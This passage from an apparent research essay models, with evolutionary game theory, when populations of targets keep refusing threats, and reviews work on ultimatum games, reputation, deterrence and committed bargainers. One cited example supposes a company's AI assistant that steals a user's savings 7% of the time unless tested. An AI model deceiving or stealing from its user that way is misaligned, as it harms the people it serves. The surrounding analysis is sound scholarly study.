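The equations treat populations as infinite, which hides much of the drift. Even so, van Schoor's calculations with equal noise of 0.1 show offers falling in sudden steps. Nearly all proposers offered 9 by time 20. They later switched to 8, and around time 570 to 7, where they stayed. Between these changes, offers barely moved while the share of responders who insisted on the current offer slowly declined. When that share reached a critical level, almost every proposer quickly switched.

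Van Schoor then simulated finite populations in which people imitate others, choosing more successful strategies more often. With a million proposers and a million responders, the offer stayed at 7 even in runs that lasted until time 80,000. With 100,000 of each, it eventually fell to 6. With 1,000 of each, it had fallen to 2 by time 1,000. Making responders ten times as noisy as proposers only slowed the decline: with 520 of each, the offer still fell to 1 after about 8,600 units of time on average, though the time varied enormously. In 215 of these runs, the offer never moved back up.

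Gale and colleagues expected random shocks to lead to the subgame-perfect outcome in what they call the ultralong run, but thought this would take too long to matter in experiments. Van Schoor's results suggest it could matter for the evolution of norms, since most human communities have far fewer than a million members. A population of a few hundred targets that hasn't seen a threat for years may be much closer to giving in than its record suggests.

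### How many new refusers does refusal need?

Suppose that something turns yielders back into refusers at rate n, regardless of what either type earns. The share of refusers then changes as

rate of change of r = (1 − r) × [n − (D − L) × b × r].

When nearly everyone refuses, r is close to 1 and b is close to the residue, m/c. Refusal then recovers from a few defections if

n > m(D − L)/c.

With m = 0.03, n has to exceed 0.03 × 4/3 = 0.04. Four in every ten thousand yielders have to become refusers each round, slightly more than the three in ten thousand non-threateners who become blind committers. If a round is a day, an annual training course would be enough if it converted one yielder in seven. The required rate is higher for threats that do more harm or cost less to carry out. n has to exceed 0.18 if D rises from 6 to 20, or 0.4 if c falls from 3 to 0.3 instead.

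When n is too small, refusal keeps declining until hardly anybody refuses. Each additional yielder makes blind commitment more profitable, so there are more threats and more refusers give in.

Even with a large enough n, if a shock causes many refusers to give in at once, the rest may follow. The table shows the share of refusers below which the rest give in, provided that the share of blind committers has had time to adjust.

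| Rate at which yielders become refusers (n) | Refusal recovers only if it stays above |
|---|---|
| 0.045 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 45% |

Bringing refusal back is much harder than keeping it. If n = 0.05 and every threatener is already a blind committer, only about 1% of targets refuse at any time, because new refusers soon suffer and give up. Refusal spreads from there only if n exceeds about 1.62, forty times the rate that would have preserved it.

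These calculations assume that refusers give in only because they see yielders doing better. Some will also give in because they forget or lose their nerve. If n = 0.1 and refusers give in for such reasons at a rate of 0.005, about 8% of targets are yielders at any time. This is well within the safe range, so refusal doesn't need to be universal to last.

Experience of threats cannot produce the new refusers, since targets who yield to a threat always fare better than those who refuse. Targets also cannot easily learn from one another's example. Van Schoor notes that people can show they will reject low offers only if they receive some, so successful deterrence removes the chances to demonstrate refusal.

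Norms from other parts of life are a more promising source of refusal. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits to the ultimatum game from everyday bargaining, where refusing a bad deal may protect a reputation or leave time to find a better one. They compare rejecting money in the laboratory with tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again. The sums are small and the occasions rare, so there is little pressure to drop the habit. Similarly, someone who learns to stand firm in situations where it benefits them may also refuse a blind committer, even though it doesn't benefit them there. However, serious threats involve larger sums, so a norm that lasts because there is little pressure to drop it may not hold when someone faces one.

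Organisations can also teach refusal by training new staff not to pay and repeating the training before they forget it. An operator of many software agents could retain refusal by retraining any that start to yield, possibly at a rate much higher than 0.04. But the training has to produce people or programs that still refuse when the threat is real, since someone who agrees with the policy and then pays is a yielder.

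Somebody also has to keep paying for the training when threats are rare. A single organisation has little incentive to do so, because its own refusers lose more than yielders would and most of the benefit goes to others. A trade association or a government that cares about all the targets has a much stronger incentive.

Such a body could also change the payoffs by fining people who yield. If they pay a fine of F each time, n only has to exceed m(D − L − F)/c. With a fine of 4, yielding loses as much as refusing, so refusal needs no new recruits to withstand selection, though the share of refusers can still drift.

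Bluffers could have a similar effect without any organisation. A yielder loses 2 to a bluffer and a refuser loses nothing, so refusal becomes the better policy overall when there are more than twice as many bluffers as blind committers. Bluffers can accumulate by drift while everyone refuses, which would leave targets facing many empty threats and few real ones. But if making a demand reduces a bluffer's payoff even slightly, bluffers become rare too and no longer help sustain refusal.

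## Does it matter whether threateners can see who will refuse?

Threateners who can see who will refuse, and select their targets accordingly, give targets a reason to refuse, because they leave refusers alone and take 2 from everyone who yields. Threateners who commit to their threats blindly give no such reason. If enough threateners are selective, targets can learn from experience that they do better by refusing, and refusal no longer depends on training or fines.

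Working out how somebody will respond takes effort. Suppose that a selective threatener pays k = 0.5 to read each target, whether or not a threat follows, and never misreads anyone. Targets can't tell which kind of threatener they face. If a share r of targets refuse, the average earnings per encounter are

blind committer: (1 − r)G − rc = 2 − 5r

selective threatener: (1 − r)G − k = 1.5 − 2r

and people who never threaten still earn 0.

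| Share of targets who refuse | Blind committer | Selective threatener | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1.5 | Threaten blindly |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.3 | Threaten blindly |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.9 | Threaten selectively |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 | Threaten selectively |
| 80% | −2 | −0.1 | Never threaten |
| 100% | −3 | −0.5 | Never threaten |

Both kinds of threatener collect from all the yielders. Blind committers don't lose k on reading each target, but they lose c on each refuser, so they do better only while rc < k. With these figures, that means refusers make up less than one sixth (k/c) of targets. Selective threatening is better than not threatening until refusers make up three quarters (1 − k/G) of targets.

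Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to find out what another will do, for example by running a copy of the other's program. They define the value of this information as the average gain from responding to each opponent individually instead of choosing one action for all of them. In the threat model, this value is the smaller of rc, the average loss on refusers from committing to threats without knowing who will refuse, and (1 − r)G, the average gain missed by never threatening. It is zero when all targets behave alike and exceeds 0.5 when between one sixth and three quarters of them refuse, the same range as before. It peaks at 1.2 when 40% refuse, so no threatener would give up more than that to learn what a target will do.

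### When refusing pays

Let b and s be the shares of blind committers and selective threateners in the threatener population. A refuser loses Db per encounter on average, and a yielder loses L(b + s). Refusing therefore pays only if

b / (b + s) < L / D = 1/3.

Blind committers have to make up less than a third of those who would threaten a yielder, so selective threateners and bluffers together have to outnumber them by more than two to one. People who never threaten don't affect the comparison.

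Refusers gain less if selective threateners make mistakes. Suppose they mistake a fraction e of refusers for yielders, threaten them, and carry out the threat. Refusing is then better than yielding only if the share of blind committers is below (L/D − e)/(1 − e), rather than L/D. If L is a third of D and they misread one refuser in ten, this limit falls from 33% to 26%. If they misread a third of refusers, refusing is no better than yielding even when nobody threatens blindly.

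### Two stable outcomes

Suppose for now that everyone in the threatener population threatens, either blindly or selectively, so that s = 1 − b. If both populations follow the replicator rule at the same speed,

rate of change of b = b(1 − b)(k − cr)

rate of change of r = r(1 − r)(L − Db).

When more than a sixth of targets refuse, blind committers do worse than selective threateners, so their share falls. Once blind committers make up less than a third of threateners, refusers do better than yielders, and as refusers spread, blind committers do even worse. When few targets refuse, reading them isn't worth the effort, so blind committers spread and refusers do worse. The population ends up either with refusal and no blind committers, or with blind threats that everyone gives in to. In principle, blind committers could stay at a third of threateners (b = 1/3) and refusers at a sixth of targets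 (r = 1/6), but any small disturbance would send the population towards one of these outcomes.

The outcome depends on the starting shares. Along any path, the quantity

L ln b + (D − L) ln(1 − b) − k ln r − (c − k) ln(1 − r)

stays constant, which makes it possible to calculate the dividing line.

| Blind committers among threateners at first | Refusal wins if more than this share of targets refuse at first |
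|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 90% | 94% |

In the earlier model, 76% of targets had to refuse at the start for refusal to take hold when 30% of threateners were blind committers and the other 70% never threatened anyone. If that 70% are selective threateners instead, just over 13% of targets is enough. Refusal takes hold more easily among threateners who would exploit yielders than among those who leave everybody alone. But the last row shows that a population already full of blind committers is still very hard to change.

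Once more than three quarters of targets are refusers, selective threatening also loses money. People who never threaten then do best, and as others copy them, both kinds of threat become rare.

Easier reading helps refusers. If k halves to 0.25, the balance point moves from one sixth refusers to one twelfth. If half of all threateners are blind at first, refusal then needs a starting share of 27% refusers to win, down from 38%. The share of blind committers at the balance point stays at a third, whatever the value of k. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is typical. As the cost of simulation changes, the equilibrium strategy of the player who can simulate usually stays the same, while the other player's changes linearly. In their example, Alice can pay $7,000 to test whether a company's AI assistant will steal her savings. In the equilibrium where the two do business, she tests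 it five times out of six and the company cheats 7% of the time. If the test were cheaper, the company would cheat less, but Alice would test just as often.

If threateners can see who will refuse without lowering their own payoff, the outcome with blind threats is no longer stable. When everyone yields, blind committers and selective threateners earn the same, so their shares drift. Refusers can spread once blind committers happen to fall below a third.

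### Refusal when threats are rare

Without selective threateners, the few blind committers who kept arriving were enough to gradually reduce refusal. Now suppose that non-threateners turn into blind committers and selective threateners, each at the earlier rate of 0.03 per unit of time. Under universal refusal, selective threateners last longer because they lose only 0.5 per encounter, while blind committers lose 3. Blind committers settle at about 1% of the threatener population and selective threateners at about 6%. Refusers then lose about 0.06 per encounter, while a yielder would lose about 0.15. Anyone who stops refusing does worse, so refusal lasts without a supply of new refusers.

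Selective threateners don't even have to appear as often as blind committers. Their residue is approximately their own entry rate divided by k. They are more than twice as common as blind committers if

(entry rate of selective threateners) / (entry rate of blind committers) > (k/c) × (D − L)/L = 1/3.

Refusers lose this protection if reading targets takes too many resources. With equal entry rates and k above about 1.5, selective threateners disappear too quickly to outnumber blind committers two to one. The protection would also fail if the police caught most selective threateners and few blind committers. Targets would face fewer threats at first, but refusers would again do worse than yielders.

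Selective threateners also limit the damage from drift. Selective threatening becomes worthwhile when the share of refusers falls below 75%, whereas blind commitment becomes worthwhile only below 40%. Selective threateners are therefore the first to benefit as refusal declines, and their threats put yielders at a disadvantage, which pushes refusal back up. This works only if some selective threateners appear before the share of refusers has fallen much further.

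### A reputation for refusing

Threateners can rarely tell directly whether a target will refuse, but they may know how the target behaved before. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) added information about past behavior to an ultimatum game with two possible offers, h and l, both below half the money. Without that information, refusal of low offers eventually disappears through drift.

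Nowak and colleagues then assumed that proposers who usually make the high offer h sometimes discover that a responder would accept less, and lower their average offer to such responders by a. In the threat model, this corresponds to some people who would otherwise never threaten becoming selective threateners. Responders who are willing to accept low offers now lose money even when all proposers are normally generous, so the drift stops. There are again two stable outcomes. When players who make and demand high offers compete with players who make and accept low ones, the second group wins only if its initial share is above 1 − h + a, which is 70% when h = 0.4 and a = 0.1. If proposers recognise and fully exploit everyone who would accept the low offer l, low offers are no longer stable, just as blind threats were not stable when reading was free.

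Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could offer and demand any share. Each accepted offer became known to a fraction w of the players. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. Offers and demands stayed close to zero when w was zero, and rose towards half the money as w increased. The figure of a half depends on the assumption that players never demand more as responders than they keep as proposers. Without it, perfect information would push offers up to nearly the whole sum. However, the result doesn't have the bias that Akdeniz and van Veelen found in the other ultimatum models.

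Proposers might also guess what responders will accept from what they would accept themselves. Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, simulated players who offered the smallest share that they would accept themselves. Their offers evolved to nearly half, whereas offers fell close to zero when players could set offers and demands separately. Guessing this way takes no effort, but it deters threats only if people who would refuse a threat also expect others to refuse, and an extortionist who is too proud to give in to threats may well expect everybody else to give in.

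Very little information may be enough to stabilise refusal. In *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) analysed a game in which people can help each other and then pay to punish those who didn't help. The two-offer ultimatum game is a special case of it. Without information about who punishes, punishment eventually disappears. But if helpful players have even a tiny chance of discovering that somebody doesn't punish, and then stop helping that person, a population of people who help and punish becomes stable. This result holds whether or not selfish players ever recognise punishers and treat them better.

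In the case of threats, this means people can keep refusing because normally harmless people might exploit them if they yielded. But a tiny risk of that isn't enough if new threateners keep arriving who commit to their threats whether or not the target will refuse. When such threateners make up 1% of the threatener population, other people have to recognise and exploit a yielder in just over 2% of encounters for refusing to be the better choice.

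Laboratory subjects seem to understand that a reputation for refusing is valuable. In *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher had people play ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, with a new proposer each time. When proposers couldn't see a responder's past rejections, the smallest offer responders would accept averaged about 3 units. When proposers could see them, the average immediately rose to more than 4, and 82% of the 94 responders raised their minimum. These subjects were already willing to refuse some offers without an audience, so the experiment shows only that reputation can strengthen an existing willingness to refuse.

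### When threateners have to pay for information

In Nowak and colleagues' model, proposers get information at no loss to themselves. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021), people must give up some of their payoff to get it. If nearly all targets refuse, nobody then has much reason to check who does, so refusers lose the benefit of their reputation.

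In their game, a passer-by (the challenger) comes across the owner (the defender) of something worth v. The challenger can respect the property or take it. If the challenger takes it, the defender can yield or fight. In each pair of payoffs, the challenger's comes first.

| Challenger | Defender yields | Defender fights |
|---|---|---|
| Respects | 0, v | 0, v |
| Takes | v, 0 | −c, −c |

Some challengers never take from defenders, and some always do. Others, called discriminators, give up some of their payoff to learn the defender's reputation and take only from defenders with a weak one. A defender can fight every time, yield every time, or fight with any probability in between.

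In Berger and De Silva's model, challengers who always take correspond to blind committers, discriminators to selective threateners, and fighters to refusers. Their main simulations set v = 1, c = 1.5 and a = 0.1. Compared with a defender whom nobody disturbs, one who yields loses 1 and one who fights loses 2.5. Doubling these numbers almost reproduces the threat model, with a gain of 2, a cost of 3, a reading cost of 0.2, a loss of 2 from yielding and a loss of 5 from refusing, where the threat model has 6. Challengers lose on average by taking when defenders fight more than v/(c + v) = 40% of the time, the same as the refusal threshold.

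Berger and De Silva's game matches the threat model less closely in other respects. In their game, the defender starts the fight, whereas in the threat model a refuser only says no and the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, so the game can't show whether threateners would back down. Defenders also have to fight at least once to earn a tough reputation, while the selective threateners in the threat model can recognise refusers who have never faced a threat.

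Berger and De Silva show that the only evolutionarily stable state is one where challengers always take and defenders always yield. A population of discriminators and fighters isn't stable, because discriminators give up some payoff to learn that every defender is tough, and challengers who respect everyone without checking do better. A population of fighters and challengers who always respect them isn't stable either, because drift can replace the fighters with yielders.

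But a set of states can be stable even if no single state in it is. In each of these states, challengers respect property and enough defenders are ready to fight. The share of fighters can drift, but if a few people try other strategies, the population returns to the set. With the payoffs above, discriminating does better than respecting property once a tenth of defenders yield, whereas always taking does better only once 60% do. Discriminators, which Berger and De Silva compare to a catalyst, therefore appear first and make fighting worthwhile again. They die out once the share of fighters has recovered.

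This result assumes that discriminators see only the defender's last response, and that people who reconsider their strategy switch to whichever is best at the time. Deterrence then evolves from most starting points, provided that getting information lowers payoffs much less than fighting does. Defenders with a tough reputation keep it because discriminators leave them alone, while those with a weak one attract more takers and so get another chance to fight.

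Berger and De Silva also simulated 10,000 people who sometimes made mistakes and who copied whichever strategy had made their friends richest. In an example run, about 70% of challengers came to respect all property and about 20% discriminated, while a little taking and fighting continued. The discriminators probably survived because mistakes and experiments kept defenders varied enough to make checking them worthwhile. Deterrence failed when the losses from fighting were small.

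### How too much information can undermine refusal

Deterrence breaks down in Berger and De Silva's model if challengers can see how often each defender fights. With the threat model's payoffs, for example, anyone who knows that a target refuses slightly more than 40% of the time will expect to lose by threatening. That target is as safe from selective threateners as one who always refuses, but loses less to a blind committer, about 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 instead of 6. Targets who refuse only some of the time therefore replace those who always refuse.

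Soon nearly all targets refuse at about the same rate, so checking their records wastes money and selective threateners disappear. Targets then gain nothing from refusing even some of the time, so those who yield spread, followed by threateners who don't check records. This collapse happened in a simulation where selective threateners saw 35 past responses. Targets' average payoff fell steadily as selective threateners saw more of their past responses, then dropped suddenly when deterrence failed. If selective threateners see only the last response, refusing some of the time doesn't work, because a target who yields once looks weak until it next refuses.

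More information had the opposite effect in Nowak and colleagues' simulations, where fairness increased as more people heard about each accepted offer. The results probably differ because people used the information differently. Nowak and colleagues' proposers went by the lowest offer a responder was known to have accepted, so a single concession could lead to lower offers later. Berger and De Silva's discriminators went by each defender's average behaviour, so defenders could concede often and still look tough enough. If so, publicising each payment to an extortionist would protect refusal better than publishing how often each target refuses.

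Information can also expose people who only pretend to be refusers. In the chain-store game, a store may fight early rivals to convince later ones that it always fights. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) summarises older results in which this bluff keeps early rivals out if the game is long enough, even if there is only a small chance that the store really would always fight. The paper then adds public signals about what kind of store it is. With these signals, the bluff can deter every early rival only if fighting costs the store less than a certain amount. If the signals are informative enough, a store that is only pretending gains almost nothing from its reputation.

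A store that really is tough is at less risk, because no rival enters once everyone is certain that the store is tough. The players in this model reason about the future instead of copying success, so the model doesn't show what would evolve. But it does suggest that when threateners can tell who will refuse, this helps targets who would refuse anyway and hurts those who refuse only to impress the next threatener.

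## Do threateners who ignore their targets outcompete those who adapt?

Selective threateners benefit from seeing who will refuse. Blind committers ignore that information, but they may benefit when targets can see that a threat is real. So far, blind committers have entered the population by accident, at a fixed rate, and refusal has removed them. If commitment gives them an advantage, they will also spread by selection, and the accidents will matter much less.

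The model has left out the targets on whom commitment works. These *adaptable targets* lose 2 if they yield and 6 if the threat is carried out, so they yield only when the chance that the threatener will carry it out is above one third.

### Visible and hidden commitment

The usual method for such questions is indirect evolution, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Players act on their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they produce. Here a blind committer would rather carry out a threat than back down, and a bluffer would rather back down. If all targets are adaptable, the two types earn the following payoffs.

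| What targets know | Blind committer | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Only that fewer than a third of threats are real | −3 | 0 |
| Only that more than a third of threats are real | 2 | 2 |
| Exactly which type they face | 2 | 0 |

When targets can't tell the types apart, blind committers never do better than bluffers. The two types tie in the second row only if targets never refuse by mistake. If 5% do, a blind committer earns 1.75 on average and a bluffer 1.9. The share of blind committers then falls to a third, at which point adaptable targets start refusing everybody and the remaining blind committers lose 3 each time. When targets can tell the types apart, blind committers earn 2 and bluffers earn nothing, so blind commitment spreads.

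The general theory contains much the same contrast between hidden and visible preferences. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, show that when people can't see each other's preferences, those who pursue only their own material payoff persist in essentially any standard setting, provided that the population forms many groups. With full information, people with other preferences may displace them. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, let players observe each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. A stable outcome has to be efficient when preferences are visible, but when they are hidden it has to be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, meaning that nobody could get a higher payoff by changing only their own action.

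The argument for efficiency relies on a "secret handshake". Suppose a population is stuck with a wasteful outcome. Newcomers who don't care how the game turns out can copy the residents when they meet residents and cooperate when they meet one another. They do as well as the residents against everyone else and better among themselves, so they spread.

That argument concerns a single population, whereas threateners and targets are usually different people. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the analysis to games between separate populations. But an efficient outcome could still be bad for targets. Carrying out a threat is inefficient because both sides lose, while a successful threat is efficient in the economist's usual sense, since undoing it would make the threatener worse off. Visible commitment could therefore lead to a world where no threats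 are carried out because every target gives in.

Enough pure refusers take away the advantage of visible commitment. If a share r of targets refuse whatever they see and the rest are adaptable, a visible blind committer earns 2 − 5r, which is negative once r exceeds 40%, the same threshold as before. But a refuser loses 6 to a visible blind committer, while an adaptable target loses only 2, and neither loses anything to a known bluffer. So targets who can recognise commitment have a reason to stop refusing, just as threateners who can recognise refusers have a reason to leave them alone. If each side can see the other's commitment, the advantage probably goes to whoever commits first, as in Schelling's account.

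### Imperfect signs

In practice, signs of commitment are seldom fully reliable. Suppose 90% of blind committers look angry when they make a demand, and so do 10% of bluffers. Whether an adaptable target believes an angry threatener is committed then depends on what share of all threateners are committed.

The population ends up with either no blind committers or about 82%, depending on whether they start out making less or more than about 5% of threats. Below 5%, most threateners who look angry are bluffing, so targets refuse everyone, and blind committers lose 3 per threat and disappear. Above 5%, targets yield to angry threateners and refuse calm ones. Blind committers look angry 90% of the time and earn an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 per threat, while bluffers look angry only 10% of the time and earn 0.2, so blind committers spread. Above 82%, so many calm threateners are committed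 that targets yield to them as well. Both types then earn about the same, but blind committers lose more when a target refuses by mistake, so their share falls back to 82%.

Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, find the same pattern in a game about trust. One person can trust another or stay away, and staying away gives both 0. If the second person honours the trust, each gets 1. If not, the first loses 1 and the second gains 2, and the first can then retaliate. In their numerical example, a vengeful person loses another 2 to inflict a harm of 4. People do the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time and are wrong 10% of the time about whether somebody is vengeful.

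When vengeful people are very rare, everyone expects betrayal and tries to stay away. When they are somewhat more common, people honour the trust of those who look vengeful. Vengeful people then earn 0.418 on average and the rest earn −0.036. Once more than 75% are vengeful, it is safest to honour everybody's trust. The others then earn more than the vengeful, 0.855 against 0.760, because they don't spend effort punishing accidents. Friedman and Singh prove that for a wide range of parameters there are only two long-run equilibria, one with no vengeful people and one with a mixture. They do not prove that the population would reach either one, and they leave open how vengefulness gets started in a large population where it is rare.

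They also do not solve the problem of faked anger, which Pinker raised too. Friedman and Singh call it the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly that resembles the toxic monarch. If bluffers learn to look as angry as blind committers, targets can once again not tell them apart.

A rare but conclusive sign can have more effect than a common but vague one. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) reports a finding by Dekel and colleagues that fully revealing signals can upset otherwise stable outcomes even if players seldom receive them. It shows that nearly uninformative signals never do so, however often players receive them. The threat model has a similar feature. A blind committer who can prove the commitment to more than 60% of targets gains by it even if almost all other threateners are bluffers, because the break-even point is 60%, where 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. A rare blind committer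 with a 90% reliable angry face gains nothing, since no target believes the face.

The 5% is a share of the threats made, so it leaves out people who never threaten. If blind committers are 1% of the threatener population and the other 99% make no threats, every threat is real, and an adaptable target gives in to all of them. Adaptable targets can refuse everyone only if blind committers are rare among the people making threats, which requires many bluffers to keep bluffing.

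### When hidden commitment still pays

In small groups, commitment can spread even if nobody can see it. Huck and Oechssler, in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*, prove that a taste for punishing unfair offers can evolve among anonymous players. Friedman and Singh explain that a vengeful person in a small group can lower other people's fitness more than their own. An animal gains the same advantage by harming one of a few local competitors.

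*Carrot or Stick* (Herold 2010) models people who interact in separate groups and adjust to how their own group behaves, without knowing any one member's preferences. In the model, a taste for rewarding friendliness survives only alongside self-interest, while a taste for punishing hostility either vanishes or becomes dominant.

To see why, suppose in the threat model that threateners work in randomly formed groups of five, like gangs with their own neighbourhoods, and that targets know how many in the local gang are committed but not which ones. Targets yield to the whole gang if at least two of its members are blind committers, because then more than a third of its threats are real. A lone blind committer is always refused and loses 3 each time, but if there are two, everyone in the gang earns 2, including the three bluffers. A bluffer needs two committed colleagues to benefit, however,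 while a blind committer needs only one. Blind committers take over if they start as more than 27% of threateners. Below that share, too many of them are alone in their gangs, and the type dies out. In gangs of two, a single blind committer is enough to make targets yield, so commitment spreads from any starting share.

Making individual threateners harder to identify may not help if their gangs keep recognisable names. Pure refusal still works against these gangs, because their reputation gains them nothing from people who never pay.

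### Obstinate and adaptable bargainers

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models direct competition between committed people and people who adapt, which none of the work above does. Two people divide a pie, and if their demands add up to more than the pie, both get nothing. An obstinate bargainer demands a fixed share whoever the opponent is. A sophisticated bargainer, whom others call responsive, recognises the opponent's strategy and takes whatever is left, or half when facing another responsive bargainer. The table shows the share each row's bargainer receives, with 80% as an example of a greedy demand.

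| Bargainer | Against one who insists on 50% | Against one who insists on 80% | Against a responsive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Insists on 80% | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Responsive | 50% | 20% | 50% |

Greedy bargainers gain only from responsive ones, because they get nothing from people who insist on half and nothing from each other. In a population of fair and responsive bargainers, somebody who demands 80% does better than the rest only if more than 62.5% are responsive, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Somebody who demands the entire pie needs more than half to be responsive. As long as most people insist on half, no greedy demand does better than insisting on half. An obstinate person who asks for less than half gets less. Ellingsen concludes that when the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate people who insist on at least half, and the only equilibrium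 outcome is an equal split.

Obstinate bargainers win in this model, but only those who won't be exploited, and they correspond to refusers. Responsive bargainers correspond to yielders and have the same effect on the population as before. They do as well as fair bargainers when nobody is greedy and better when somebody is, because they accept 20% where fair bargainers get nothing. Their share of the population can therefore drift upwards until greed becomes an advantage.

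In a sufficiently noisy environment, responsive and greedy bargainers appear together even in equilibrium, and some encounters end in conflict. Ellingsen's 1995 version of the paper explains that flexibility attracts greediness. In a made-up example, the pie is worth 0.6 or 1.4 with equal probability, and obstinate people fix their demands before they know its size. If everyone insists on 0.5, they fail to agree when the pie is small and leave 0.4 unclaimed when it is large, so each earns 0.25 on average. A responsive newcomer who sees the pie takes 0.1 or 0.9, which averages 0.5, so responsive people spread. But someone who insists on 0.6 can always get it from responsive people, who average only 0.5 with each other.

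In one stable outcome, half the population is responsive and half insists on 0.6. Two people who insist on 0.6 meet in a quarter of encounters, and half of those meetings end without a deal because the pie is too small, so one encounter in eight ends in conflict. Everyone earns 0.45 on average, less than if everyone were responsive.

Uncertainty about the amount at stake may matter less to targets who never pay than to bargainers who always demand half, because only the bargainers need to know the amount to follow their rule. But targets can also be uncertain about how much harm a threat would do. A firm that never pays will sometimes refuse when paying would have saved it from ruin, and such cases make flexibility attractive again.

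Noise can also upset the equal split when the pie's size is certain. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel 2004, later published in *Computational Economics*) simulated 100 people playing a version of Ellingsen's game for 50,000 periods. People copied successful strategies, and 1% of the time they adopted a random one instead. Without responsive strategies, nearly everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so.

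With responsive strategies, the norm of splitting equally repeatedly broke down. In one run, the population split the pie equally for a long time, but shortly before period 20,000 many people became responsive, partly by drift. This had no visible effect, because responsive and fair people also split equally. Around period 23,000, a few mutants who demanded everything exploited the many responsive people and spread quickly. Soon almost everybody demanded everything, so nobody reached an agreement and average payoffs were close to zero. Other fixed demands and responsive strategies then came and went for almost 10,000 periods before the equal split returned.

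The damage depended on how people learned. When everyone updated at once every 50 periods by copying the best of five people they happened to observe, the average deviation from an equal demand was 0.22, or more than 40% of the fair share. When they copied the most successful person in the whole population, the deviation was 0.03. Breakdowns were more frequent under this second rule but much shorter, because everyone quickly switched to each strategy in turn until they reached the fair one. Average payoffs were 0.30 under the first rule and 0.46 under the second, compared with 0.50 for permanent agreement.

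Recovery was possible partly because greedy bargainers ended up facing each other. Extortionists usually don't face each other. If they threaten only outsiders, they can all be blind committers and still collect from every yielder. So the bargaining models probably overstate how much greed limits itself, and may also overstate how much a temporary loss of refusers would hurt the threateners.

### When adapting has a price

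Adaptable people have to work out whom they are facing, and fixed behaviour avoids that effort. Sethi and Franke (1995), in *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure*, modelled this kind of competition among people deciding how much to produce. Naive people followed a rule of thumb that took nothing from their payoff, while sophisticated people gave up some of theirs to form accurate expectations. The sophisticated people did well if that sacrifice was small.

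In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2003) add this cost to a game where people gain by seeming stubborn. In such models, two players can each hold out or concede, and there is a small chance that either is a committed type who never concedes. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain in *Reputational Bargaining* that rational players imitate committed ones for a while, hoping the other side will concede first. Each concedes at the rate that makes waiting and conceding equally good for the opponent.

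Suppose that both demand 60% of a dollar and that delay makes the dollar lose value at 10% a year. If player i demands αᵢ and values money at the discount rate rᵢ, player j's rate of conceding is

rᵢ(1 − αⱼ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1) = 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per year.

If each player starts with a 1% chance of being committed, the stand-off can last 23 years before a player who still hasn't conceded is certain to be committed. A rational player expects no more than the 40 cents they would get by conceding at once, so delay wastes about 20 cents of the dollar. If both demanded 95 cents, each would expect 5 cents and delay would waste nearly the whole dollar. A player who demands less is in a stronger position. For example, a player who asks for 55 cents when the other asks for 60 builds a reputation for commitment faster, and the other, if rational, concedes immediately with a probability of about 40%.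 If the initial chance of commitment is one in a million, that probability rises to about 78%, because the reputations take longer to build.

Most such models assume that some players are committed. Abreu and Sethi ask whether evolution would keep these players, given that rational players lose a little by being more sophisticated. They find that an evolutionarily stable population must include some committed players, however small that loss is. Stability also limits which committed types can coexist, how common each type is, and how common rational players are. The outcomes can still vary widely. In the 2001 version of their paper, they range from immediate agreement to waste of the entire surplus, with committed types most common near the two ends of that range.

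The restriction on types arises partly because someone who insists on 60% needs partners who will settle for 40%, and two people who both insist on 60% never agree. Committed types can therefore be modest as well as greedy. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) found that when they introduced obstinate bargainers into a laboratory game, other subjects imitated them, and some made opening demands that accommodated the obstinate bargainers. With threats, the presence of some blind committers may likewise produce bluffers and yielders.

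Blind committers can die out under the theorem, because the fixed types that survive need not make threats. In the threat model, "never threaten" and "always refuse" are both fixed rules, and a population that follows them has no adaptable people. Selective threateners do best only when between one sixth and three quarters of targets refuse, and outside that range fixed behaviour does best.

Adaptable targets are in a similar position. Suppose they lose 0.1 by finding out for certain whether each threat is real. If a share x of threats are real, an adaptable target loses 0.1 + 2x per threat, a refuser loses 6x and a yielder loses 2. Adapting is the best policy when between 2.5% and 95% of threats are real. Refusers do better below that range, where checking loses more than it saves, and yielders do better above it. This gives refusers an advantage they didn't have when checking involved no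 loss, but it again depends on bluffers, because without them nearly every threat is real.

The theorem does count against the hope that evolution will replace stubborn threateners with calculating ones, whom refusal deters. Calculating takes effort and brings no benefit once most targets behave alike, so a stable population may have few calculating threateners left to deter.

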